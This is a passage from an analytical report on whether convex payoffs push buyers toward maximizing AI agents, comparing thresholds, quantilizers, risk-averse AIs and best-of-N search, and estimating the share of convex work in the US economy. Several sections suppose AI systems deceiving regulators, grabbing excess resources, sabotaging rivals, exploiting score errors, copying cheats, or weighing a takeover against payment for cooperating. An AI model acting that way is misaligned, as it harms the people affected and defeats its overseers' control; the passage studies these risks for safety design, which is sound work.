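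Weaver's method assumes that verifiers make independent mistakes, so it could give too much weight to a group that shares the same error. Iyengar's results suggest that its success depends on the subject. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent using AI judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43 percent of the time, less often than using a single judge's verdict.

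### Slow tests, long jobs and rivals

Proofs and fast programs suit this method because a computer can check thousands of them at little expense. A drug company can't put 10,000 molecules through human trials, so it has to filter them with laboratory tests. How well those tests predict a drug's effects in people limits what a larger search can find.

Testing everything at once also gives up the chance to learn from one result before trying the next. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* models this trade-off and finds that parallel testing is faster but takes more tests. For example, suppose one of 1,024 successive versions of a program introduced a fault. An engineer could find that version in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining versions and discarding half, but would need about a thousand tests if they all had to be chosen in advance.

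Long jobs have a similar problem if the company can check only the finished result. When an agent gets each of 100 steps right 90 percent of the time, it needs about 38,000 complete runs on average to get one without a mistake. If a verifier can check each step, the agent can retry the failed ones and finish in about 111 step attempts. But many steps have no such check, and an agent can't retry some steps, such as emailing a customer.

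Markets add another difficulty, because a strategy can do well on past prices by luck. Suppose a fund tests 1,000 worthless trading strategies on one year of data. The best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 by luck alone, higher than the GPT-4 news strategy's 2.97. Even a good strategy can stop working once rivals copy it. A lawyer can generate 1,000 briefs but file only one, and no verifier can determine how the other side will reply. The lawyer could test the briefs against a simulated opponent, but the brief that does best against the simulation may not do best against the real opponent.

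### Is the whole system a maximizer?

A filter that keeps the highest-scoring candidate always chooses a higher score over a lower one, as a maximizing agent does. If the number of candidates is fixed, the search ends when all of them have been scored. If a company keeps buying more candidates for as long as the best score rises, the open-ended goal comes from the company.

The system still lacks much of what makes a maximizing agent dangerous. A run that ends after an hour gains little from money or computing power it could only use later. The verifier can't act on the world, and the company can switch everything off between runs. People can also inspect the winning candidate before using it.

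Filtering once also limits how much the search can raise the odds of a rare, harmful result. Keeping the best of N candidates can make any result at most N times as likely as in a single try, because the result has to be among the N to be kept. If one program in a billion contains a hidden backdoor, the best of 1,000 will contain one at most one time in a million. This protection is weakest where the tail is heavy, because a large N brings the most benefit there. The company in the first table that tests 7,854 designs could make a rare, harmful design up to 7,854 times as likely.

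Evolutionary search loses most of this protection because each round builds on the previous round's winners. Ten rounds of keeping the best of 1,000 could make a particular sequence of changes up to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, times more likely, a limit too large to matter in practice. Training a model on the winners also carries selection from one round to the next. Rao and colleagues show that if a solution turns up only once in N tries, the change needed to make the model produce it reliably grows at least with the logarithm of N. More selection didn't improve their models. A small Llama model trained on the best of 16 solutions averaged 20.7 percent on five mathematics tests, compared with 21.7 percent for one trained on the best of two.

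The kind of candidate matters as much as the selection method. A business plan can direct people and money for years, whereas a proof does nothing after the checker accepts it. If a company generates 10,000 plans, scores them by predicted profit and carries out the best, the chosen plan may involve deceiving regulators or acquiring far more resources than the company intended. This can happen without any component having that goal, as long as the deception or extra resources raise the predicted profit and the people reviewing the plan miss the problem.

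## Whether convex payoffs call for agents that maximize

Suppose a company generates 10,000 business plans, a number it chose in advance, and carries out the best one. If convex payoffs create demand for maximizing agents, that limit must cost the company money. The argument that it does has four steps. First, in some work, extra performance keeps paying. Second, buyers of that work therefore want the agent that performs best. Third, an agent with no stopping point performs better than one that stops. Fourth, no safer design earns nearly as much.

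Extra performance keeps paying in many of the markets above, and competition gives buyers there good reason to want capable agents, as Gwern argued. But an agent can be very capable and still stop. A model that can prove a famous conjecture is no less capable if it stops once the proof checker accepts the proof. Many of the payoffs above are also convex in quality but concave in spending, so there is a point at which a buyer does best to stop spending. The case for maximizing agents therefore depends on whether buyers lose much by stopping there, and on whether safer designs can capture most of the gain.

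### The best place to stop

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out when to end a search in which each try costs money and the searcher keeps only the best result. The best policy turns out to be a threshold. When all tries are alike and results arrive at once, the searcher should stop at the first result above z, where

c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

Here c is the cost of a try and X is its uncertain value. The right side is the average improvement on z from one more try, so a searcher who already has z gains nothing, on average, by trying again.

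Suppose each try costs 1 cent and values follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 and a tail exponent of 2. If the best result so far is worth z dollars, one more try improves on it by 1/z dollars on average. This equals the cost of a try when z is 100, so the best threshold for stopping is $100. The search then takes 10,000 tries and costs $100 on average, and it ends with a result worth $200 on average, for a profit of $100. Stopping at the first result above $50 or above $150 would earn $75 on average. A threshold of $200 breaks even, a threshold of $300 loses $300, and an agent that never stops only adds to its costs.

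Heavier tails raise the threshold steeply. At the same cost per try, the best policies are:

| Tail exponent | Threshold | Average number of tries | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7 | 354 | $3.54 |
| 2 | $100 | 10,000 | $100 |
| 1.5 | $40,000 | 8 million | $80,000 |

When the exponent is 1 or less, as in several of the samples of patents and startups, the formula gives no threshold because the expected gain from another try is infinite. Real values have a maximum, so in practice there is a threshold. With an exponent of 1 and a maximum of $1 million, the agent should keep searching until it finds something worth about $990,000. It would still be satisficing, but it would search almost as hard as a maximizing agent.

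The company also has to know how heavy the tail is. If it sets the threshold at $100 because it believes the exponent is 2, but the exponent is really 3, its agent will need a million tries on average and spend $10,000 to find something worth $150. A spending limit of $100 would cut the expected loss to about $70. Weitzman lists other simplifications, including that the searcher can't learn about later tries from earlier ones or run several at once.

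An agent that stops at a threshold may still try risky options first. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can develop two production processes but will use only one. The safe process costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal odds. The risky process costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. By itself, the safe process is worth 55.5 and the risky one only 19.7. Yet the company should develop the risky process first, because success would end the search. That order is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the reverse. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains that each option's threshold depends only on its own cost and distribution. The company can therefore rank its projects by threshold and stop when its best result so far beats every remaining threshold.

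### When rivals move the threshold

In a contest, the right threshold depends on what rivals do, so a company can't fix it in advance. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's search contest, if AI makes attempts ten times cheaper, each of the two companies should keep searching until it finds a result ten times as rare. A company that kept its old threshold would win only 5 percent of the time. Its profit wouldn't fall, because neither company was making one and it would also spend only a tenth as much. But a company with an advantage over its rival would be making a profit, which it could lose by keeping its old threshold.

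The company can set a stricter target whenever its rivals improve. If a rival releases a program that finishes a task in 80 seconds, the company can ask its agent for one that takes 75. The agent stops when it reaches 75, and people decide whether to start another round. This should work in drug design or chip design, where a round takes months, but less well where rivals respond within minutes. Telling the agent to stay ahead of the rival at all times would remove the wait for people to decide, but then nothing would limit how much the agent may have to improve the program. The agent could also meet that goal by sabotaging the rival, which it has no reason to do when its target is 75 seconds.

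### Choosing from the best fraction

A threshold limits how good a result the agent looks for, but not how it achieves that result. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed the quantilizer to limit both. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take in its place, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

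According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that choosing from the top 10 percent of a trusted distribution of actions causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as choosing from the whole distribution. For the top 1 percent, the limit is 100 times. As with best-of-N selection, the limit holds because choosing from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before.

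If the values of the trusted actions follow a power law with exponent α, choosing from the top fraction q multiplies the average value by q^(−1/α).

| Fraction used | Value, α = 3 | Value, α = 2 | Value, α = 1.5 | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 4.6 times | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
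| 0.01% | 22 times | 100 times | 464 times | 10,000 times |

The limit on harm grows faster than the value in every column. Suppose an ordinary trusted action earns $100 and does $1 of harm that the score ignores, and α is 2. An agent that picks from the top 1 percent of actions earns $1,000 on average and does at most $100 of harm on average, so the buyer nets at least $900 on average. This guaranteed minimum is highest, at $2,500, when the agent picks from the top 1 in 2,500 actions. At the top 1 in 10,000, the harm could be as large as the earnings.

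The best guarantee comes from the top 1 in about 190 actions when the exponent is 3, and from the top 1 in about 300,000 when it is 1.5. A buyer in a heavy-tailed market therefore has a strong incentive to narrow the fraction until the quantilizer behaves much like a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that narrowing the fraction can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

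The limits describe the worst case, in which the most harmful actions are also the highest-scoring ones. If harm is unrelated to the score, choosing from a narrower fraction does no extra harm. But a buyer who can't tell which case applies can rely only on the worst-case guarantee, which weakens over many decisions. Ten independent choices from the top 10 percent can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as it would be without that selection. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

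*Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of where the trusted distribution comes from. If it consists of what chemists normally do, the agent will rarely try a method that no chemist would think of, and those methods may offer the largest gains. The two sources also disagree about whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. MIRI suggests that it can avoid handing its work to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* counters that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its design when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's answer seems sound for a single decision, but it depends on building maximizers being very rare in that distribution, and engineers who build AI for a living might do so quite often.

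### Paying a cautious agent to take risks

Another approach is to let the agent always want more, but make it cautious about large gambles. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems so that each extra dollar of their own matters less to them than the last. Their example is an AI that values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This AI always prefers more money, but $500 already gives it more than 99 percent of the value that any amount could. If it sees a 50 percent chance of taking over the world and a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, a promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. The bargain fails only if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, which could be true of an extremely powerful system.

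Thornley and MacAskill argue that a cautious AI could still be useful for work with convex payoffs, where the best choices are often gambles, because it is cautious about its own money, not its employer's. Most hedge fund traders are cautious about their own wealth too, so funds design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money.

Suppose a fund's AI can choose a trade that makes $1 million for certain or one with an even chance of making $3 million or nothing. The fund prefers the gamble, which makes $1.5 million on average. If the AI gets $100 for every $1 million it makes, it compares a certain $100, worth 0.63 to it, with an even chance of $300, worth 0.48, and picks the safe trade. To offset the AI's caution, its pay has to rise faster than the profit, and a payment rule that Thornley and MacAskill derive for training can do this. The rule could pay $10.54 for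 making $1 million and $35.67 for making $3 million, which the AI values at 0.1 and 0.3. The gamble is then worth 0.15 to the AI, more than the 0.1 for the safe trade, so it picks the trade the fund prefers.

An AI that earns bonuses for gains also needs matching fines for losses. With bonuses alone, it would accept an even chance of making $3 million or losing $4 million, a bet that loses the fund $500,000 on average. A fine of $33.65 for losing $4 million would make it refuse.

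If the AI receives one amount for winning a single-winner contest and a smaller amount for losing, its caution makes no difference, because it can improve its prospects only by raising its chance of winning. The company would still have to limit the AI's spending.

Cases are harder when the buyer can't judge the work. If a company can't tell a good drug target from a bad one, it can't pay more for the good one. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, when the quality is clear, auditing some of the work in depth, having another AI criticize it, and keeping the first AI unsure how well people can evaluate it. If payment comes after five years and the AI discounts the future by 10 percent a year, the $394 becomes $633.

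Late payment suits drug targets, because trials eventually show which ones work. It suits legal strategy less well, because a client sees how one case ended but not how it would have ended with different arguments. The AI must also think it is more likely to be paid for good work than to be paid for bad work or succeed in a rebellion. If it expects careless work to pass, promising more money won't help, because careless work would earn that money too.

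Some of today's models are already cautious, and more so at higher stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports each model's risk premium, which is the percentage by which it prices a gamble below the average payoff. The premium rose from about 5 percent at the lowest stakes to about 15 percent at $10 million for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Two open models stayed close to neutral at every scale. A fund that tests a model with a small account may therefore find that it trades more cautiously with the full portfolio.

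Developers can also train models to be cautious. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) did so with models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the caution carried over to situations unlike those in training. The amount of training text mattered by far the most. A real opportunity to seize power would be very different from the situations tested, and nobody can safely give a model one as a test.

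### High scores that come from errors

All these designs need a score that reflects what the buyer wants. Most scores are proxies, and searching harder for a high score also finds the proxy's largest mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value and X is the error. They study a common way of training language models, in which the developer rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving far from its original behavior. The measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model behaves exactly as before.

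If the error has a heavy tail, a model can reach any average score with almost no KL penalty and no gain in true value. Suppose the error has a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 2, so that it normally exceeds 1,000 once in a million outputs. A model that produced an error that large once in every 100 outputs would raise its average score by about 20, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Producing an error above a million once in every 100,000 outputs would raise the score by about the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.00015, and the model's other outputs would be no better than before.

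If the error and the true value both have light tails and are independent, the result reverses. As the developer relaxes the penalty, the true value of the best model rises without limit, provided the true value has no maximum.

Setting a high threshold doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among the actions that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen action approaches that of an ordinary action as the threshold rises. For example, if the true value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error has the same heavy tail as before, actions that score about 5 have an average true value of 0.76. The average falls to 0.15 at a score of 20 and to 0.03 at 100.

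In markets that reward extreme results, true values often have heavy tails too, so the benefit of picking extreme scores depends on whether true values or errors have the heavier tail. Suppose true values have the heavier tail, with an exponent of 2 against 3 for errors, and both have a minimum of 1. About 99 percent of scores above 100 then come mainly from a high true value. If the exponents are swapped, about 99 percent come mainly from a large error. A venture fund or a drug company therefore gains from searching for extreme scores only if its test rarely makes extreme errors.

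The evidence on actual reward models is limited but fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two small ones were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A language model that used the best text they found 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Tests of two small models can't show how the scores used to train larger systems behave, especially scores such as profit, which can have heavy tails.

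Capping each output's score prevents the problem, because no single error can then be enormous. A cap on only the average score can make the problem worse, because a model near the cap gains more by reducing the penalty than by doing better work. But capping each output's score also removes the reward for exceptional results, so a buyer who needs them has to improve the test instead.

Errors could also spread between agents that can see each other's work. If one of 1,000 agents finds a way to cheat the score and the others copy it, the company gets many copies of one cheat instead of 1,000 independent attempts. Keeping the runs separate prevents this, but also stops the agents from sharing good ideas.

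### Designs that can replace a maximizer

The table shows when each design can earn most of what a maximizing agent would. Maximizers still have the clearest advantage in contests where rivals respond faster than people can reset a threshold and where nobody can judge the work until it is too late to change it.

| Source of convexity | Satisficing agent with a high threshold | Quantilizer | Risk-averse agent | Generate-and-filter search |
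|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Enough if it stops where further improvement costs more than it earns | Enough for improving on familiar methods, but not for finding very unusual ones | Enough if the buyer can eventually judge the work | Enough if a verifier can rank finished work |
| Rank | Enough if people can raise the threshold as rivals improve | Often not enough, because a rival can choose from a narrower fraction | Enough if pay depends on winning and the buyer limits spending | Enough against a known result, but weaker against a rival who reacts |
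| Variance | Enough if the buyer knows the tail and the cost of each try | Enough with moderate tails, but risky with heavy ones | Enough if bonuses rise fast enough and losses bring fines | Enough if the verifier's false alarms are rarer than real winners |

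## How much of the economy has convex payoffs

There seems to be no published estimate of the share of work with convex payoffs. Official statistics group companies by what they sell, which doesn't separate convex work from other work, since a single law firm may handle both simple wills and billion-dollar lawsuits. A rough estimate is still possible by multiplying the size of each sector by a judgment of how much of its work is convex.

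### By sector

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures each industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other industries. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) gives $430 billion for securities and investment firms in 2024. For the same year, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) gives $388 billion for legal services, and a companion BEA table gives $191 billion for performing arts, spectator sports and museums.

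The other sizes are less exact. The National Science Foundation estimated US spending on research and development at about $940 billion in 2023, and drug research makes up roughly $100 billion of that. The table includes only the drug industry's research, because making pills from an approved formula is routine. The research firm Gartner estimated worldwide spending on information security at about $193 billion in 2024, and the table uses an assumed US share of $80 billion.

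The low shares include only work where each further improvement in results probably earns more than the last, as when a better forecast lets a fund trade larger amounts. The high shares also include work where this is plausible but uncertain. Nobody has measured these shares, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

| Sector | Size | Share judged convex | Convex work | Reason for the range |
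|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and investments | $430 billion | 20–70% | $86–301 billion | Trading and choosing investments often are; processing orders and keeping accounts are not |
| Legal services | $388 billion | 10–40% | $39–155 billion | Large disputes and deals may be; wills, leases and standard contracts are not |
| Drug research | $100 billion | 30–80% | $30–80 billion | Choosing targets and molecules often is; much of the work of running trials is not |
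| Other research and development | $840 billion | 10–50% | $84–420 billion | Frontier research often is; adapting and testing existing products usually is not |
| Software security | $80 billion | 10–50% | $8–40 billion | Removing the last flaws may be; installing updates and managing passwords are not |
| Arts, sports and museums | $191 billion | 20–60% | $38–115 billion | Stars and top teams are; most museums and small theaters are not |
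| Total | $2,029 billion | 14–55% | $285–1,111 billion | |

US GDP was about $29.3 trillion in 2024, so convex work in these sectors makes up 1 to 4 percent of it. About two-fifths of the gap between the low and high totals comes from research outside the drug industry, where the least is known. Some double counting remains because a security company's research can appear in two rows.

The shares are for payoffs that are convex in quality. Fewer payoffs are convex in spending, so an estimate of their share would be lower. Some of the best-known examples are also tiny. Speed races in the world's stock markets are worth an estimated $5 billion a year, about 1 percent of the value added by US securities firms alone.

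Counting whole sectors would give a much larger number, about 16 percent of GDP. Finance and insurance made up 7.7 percent at the end of 2024, according to BEA's *Finance and Insurance as a Percentage of GDP* (2026). Professional, scientific and technical services added $2.36 trillion that year, or another 8 percent, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). But these sectors include bank branches, car insurance, bookkeeping and building surveys, where payoffs are mostly concave.

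Securities, legal services, and arts and sports together grew only slightly as a share of GDP, from about 3.1 percent in 1997 to 3.4 percent in 2024. The securities industry is volatile. Its value added halved in 2008 and grew by 14 percent in 2025.

### By occupation

In *A Grand Gender Convergence* (2014), the economist Claudia Goldin found that pay in business, finance and law rises more than proportionally with hours. If pay rises with hours to the power 1.2, for example, someone who works 60 hours a week earns 2.3 times as much as someone who works 30. Goldin argues that this happens because clients want a particular person who knows their business and can answer at any time, and two people each working half the hours can't easily replace that person.

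Pharmacists are Goldin's main counterexample. Their hourly pay is high but hardly depends on how many hours they work. Shared computer records and standard products let one pharmacist take over from another without the customer losing anything.

This is direct evidence of convex pay, but hours measure availability more than performance. People who work long hours may be more able or ambitious, which would make the curve look steeper than it is. AI could also remove the source of the convexity, because an agent can answer at any hour and hand a complete record to a copy of itself.

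Two worker ratings in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, look relevant. They measure, on five-point scales, how much competition a job involves and how serious an uncorrected mistake would usually be. A high competition rating suggests that rank matters. But it doesn't distinguish a salesperson who loses one small commission to a rival from a trader who loses the whole profit, and it leaves out scientists who have no rival but could still gain a lot from a better idea.

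Jobs that score high on the rating for mistakes are mostly ones that have to be done reliably. An airline pilot's mistake can kill hundreds of people, yet a perfect landing earns the airline no more than a safe one. Counting such jobs as convex would therefore include many where the payoff stops rising once performance passes a very high threshold. Both ratings are also averages for a whole occupation, so a lawyer who writes wills and one who fights billion-dollar lawsuits get the same score. Multiplying these ratings by employment would produce a precise-looking number with little meaning.

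### By income

If convex work is the highest-paid work, it should be common among the people with the highest incomes. Executives, managers, supervisors and financial professionals make up about 60 percent of the top 0.1 percent of American earners, according to Bakija, Cole and Heim (2012), who used occupations reported on tax returns. EPI, a US think tank, used the same data to show the share of national income that each group in the top 0.1 percent received in 2005.

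| Group within the top 0.1 percent | Share of national income | Share of the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, managers and supervisors outside finance | 4.7% | 46% |
| Finance workers, including executives | 2.1% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 3.6% | 35% |
| Total | 10.3% | 100% |

Finance is therefore far more common among top earners than in the economy as a whole. Equitable Growth's *Who are the top 1 percent and 0.1 percent of income earners?* supports this for a later period. It reports that 31 percent of the top 1 percent of earners worked in the finance industry between 2008 and 2012, though that figure can include a bank's lawyers and programmers.

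The sector estimate also leaves out most executives because they work in every industry, though their pay can be convex in talent, as in the assignment model. Adding all 4.7 percent to the high estimate would bring it to between 8 and 9 percent. That is too high, partly because the 4.7 percent includes capital gains, which may come from owning shares rather than from managing.

Many people who call themselves executives don't run large companies. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2019) linked 11 million firms to their owners and found that a typical business owned by someone in the top 0.1 percent is regional, such as a car dealer or a beverage distributor, with about $20 million in sales and 100 employees.

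These owners matter a great deal to their businesses, whose profits fell by about three-quarters after an owner retired or died early. But an income can depend on skill without being convex in it. A car dealer with the only franchise in town may earn a lot by running it competently, but running it even better won't attract buyers from across the country.

Physicians are another large exception. According to Bakija and colleagues, people in medicine received about 9 percent of the top 1 percent's income in 2005. Long training and limits on who may practice keep physicians' pay high, but each can treat only a limited number of patients. High pay is therefore a poor guide to whether an individual job has convex payoffs, even though convex work is clearly overrepresented among top earners.

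### Where companies spend on AI

Convex work could still dominate the demand for AI if the companies that do it spend much more on AI than others. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked senior executives in the US about their companies' AI budgets. Companies expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026, or about $280 billion in total. The average was $3,470 in professional and business services and nearly $900 in manufacturing.

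Professional and business services employ about a sixth of private-sector workers, so by these figures they account for roughly 28 percent of AI spending. But the sector includes accountants, cleaning companies and temp agencies as well as law firms and laboratories.

Paying for AI is common in both kinds of work. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), which uses payments by more than 70,000 of the company's US business customers, 81 percent of technology and media businesses paid for AI in July. So did 73 percent of finance and insurance businesses, 60 percent of manufacturers, 49 percent of retailers and 43 percent of health care businesses.

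The amounts companies spend on AI differ far more than the adoption rates. Among companies in Ramp's data that use AI, the median spends $11.95 per employee a month, while the top 1 percent spend more than $7,400. Barrero and colleagues found that more than half of companies expect to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expect to spend at least $2,800.

Heavy spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean that a company has convex payoffs. Ramp's figures include computing infrastructure, and some heavy spenders are probably startups that build AI into products they sell. A startup that answers a million customer service questions a day needs a lot of computing, even if each answer only has to be good enough. Companies backed by venture capital spend a median of $76.29 per employee a month, about ten times as much as those owned by private equity firms.

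The choice of model is a better test, because buyers who gain little from extra quality should choose a cheaper model. In a March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated the value of each task from the wages of people who normally do it. For each extra $10 of hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus, then its most capable class of models, rose by 1.5 percentage points on its website and app. Among developers who connect their own software to Claude, the increase was 2.8 points.

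Going from a $30-an-hour task to an $80-an-hour one raises the use of Opus by 7.5 points in the first group and 14 in the second. Buyers are somewhat more willing to pay for quality when the work is worth more. On the website and app, paying users chose Opus for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. Some of that gap may come from students trying to stay within their usage limits.

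People also use more computing on better-paid work. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one from the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used 2.5 times as many tokens.

Pharmacists are an exception here too. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens. A question about whether two drugs interact has a short answer even when a highly paid person asks it.

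However, sorting conversations by occupation is unreliable. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, point out that a classifier usually has the text of a chat but no information about who wrote it, so it may classify a lawyer revising a $1 billion contract as an editor. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 percent of chats fell under editing written material, a task that belongs to occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers.

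Bick and colleagues avoided this problem by asking a representative sample of workers about their own tasks. AI use was highest in management and professional jobs, especially in business, finance and computing, but in most occupations fewer than half of workers used it. This pattern only partly matches the convex sectors, because the jobs with the highest use also involve a lot of routine writing and analysis.

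Coding, the largest use of Claude, shows why neither wages nor token use can establish how much of the economy has convex payoffs. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations on Anthropic's website and app in February. Programmers are well paid and apps take many tokens to build, but much of the work is finished once the program does what the customer asked. Automated trading is closer to convex work, and its share of use by developers at least doubled in three months. Anthropic doesn't say how large that share is, and some of the use is only monitoring markets and informing traders.

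### Output, profit and the demand for better AI

A sector's share of output can differ widely from its share of profit. Between 2019 and 2020, securities firms' value added rose 11 percent, while the after-tax profits of corporations in the industry rose 83 percent, from $28.4 billion to $52.0 billion, according to BEA's *Corporate profits after tax* (2025). The profit figures exclude trading firms and hedge funds organized as partnerships, whose profits go directly to the partners.

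Buyers can differ even more in how much they would pay for the best AI, because that depends on how much more they gain from it than from the next-best model. Suppose an economy has only two businesses, a payroll company and a trading firm.

| | Payroll company | Trading firm | Trading firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | $1 billion | $100 million | 9% |
| Profit | $50 million | $60 million | 55% |
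| Gain from the best model over the next best | $1 million | $20 million | 95% |

The payroll company may buy more AI than the trading firm, but a developer deciding whether to build a better model would expect nearly all the extra revenue to come from the trading firm.

The same calculation works for the whole economy. The next table shows the share of demand for better AI that would come from convex work if buyers there were willing to pay several times as much for it, per dollar of output, as buyers elsewhere.

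| Willingness to pay relative to other work | Share of demand if convex work is 1% of output | Share of demand if it is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1% | 4% |
| 4 times | 4% | 14% |
| 20 times | 17% | 45% |
| 100 times | 50% | 81% |

Nobody has measured how many times more convex work spends on the best models than other work does. Professional and business services spend about four times as much on AI per employee as manufacturers do, but that figure covers all AI, not just the best models. In the trading example, the multiple is 200. Convex work could therefore strongly influence how much capability developers build into their models, even if it stays a small part of the economy.

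### Whether returns to intelligence level off

The economy as a whole may gain less and less from better AI even if some companies' payoffs are convex. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that intelligence is useful only in combination with physical inputs. A better recipe still needs a cook and a kitchen, and a hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs beds. Their model combines physical production P and intelligence I into output:

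Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here τ is the weight on the physical part, and ρ sets how easily intelligence and the physical part can replace each other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, so each is of limited use without the other, and output has a ceiling set by P. For example, let τ be 0.5, ρ be −1 and P be 1. Raising intelligence from 1 to 2 increases output by 33 percent, and raising it from 2 to 4 increases output by a further 20 percent. Infinite intelligence would only double the original output. This resembles weak-link models of growth, with physical work as the bottleneck.

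If intelligence could easily replace physical work, output would have no ceiling. At ρ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by about 30, compared with 1.98 at ρ = −1. Each addition of intelligence still adds less output than the last, so the payoff to the whole economy is concave in both cases. Kording and Marinescu base their main case on how well machines replace workers in manufacturing, which makes intelligence and physical work complements, but nobody has measured ρ for intelligence directly.

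The evidence offered for this idea comes from research, information technology and generative AI. Research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year, even as the number of researchers and the power of their computers grew. At its peak, information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth. In a 2024 survey, American workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, which averages to 1.4 percent across all workers, including those who didn't use it.

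All of this is consistent with saturation, but also with other explanations. Research may be getting harder because people solved the easier problems first, and the survey covers chatbots far weaker than today's agents. The limit also depends on the kind of work, since a proof or a trading strategy needs few physical inputs beyond computers, while a new drug needs laboratories and patients.

The model holds the physical inputs of the whole economy fixed, but a single company can get more of them. Suppose there are 100 car factories and one carmaker's AI becomes much better at running them. That carmaker can outbid rivals for their factories, so its profit can rise faster and faster as its AI improves. Total output still can't exceed what 100 well-run factories can make. Companies may therefore keep paying for better AI after most of the gains to the economy have run out, because part of each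 company's gain comes from its rivals.
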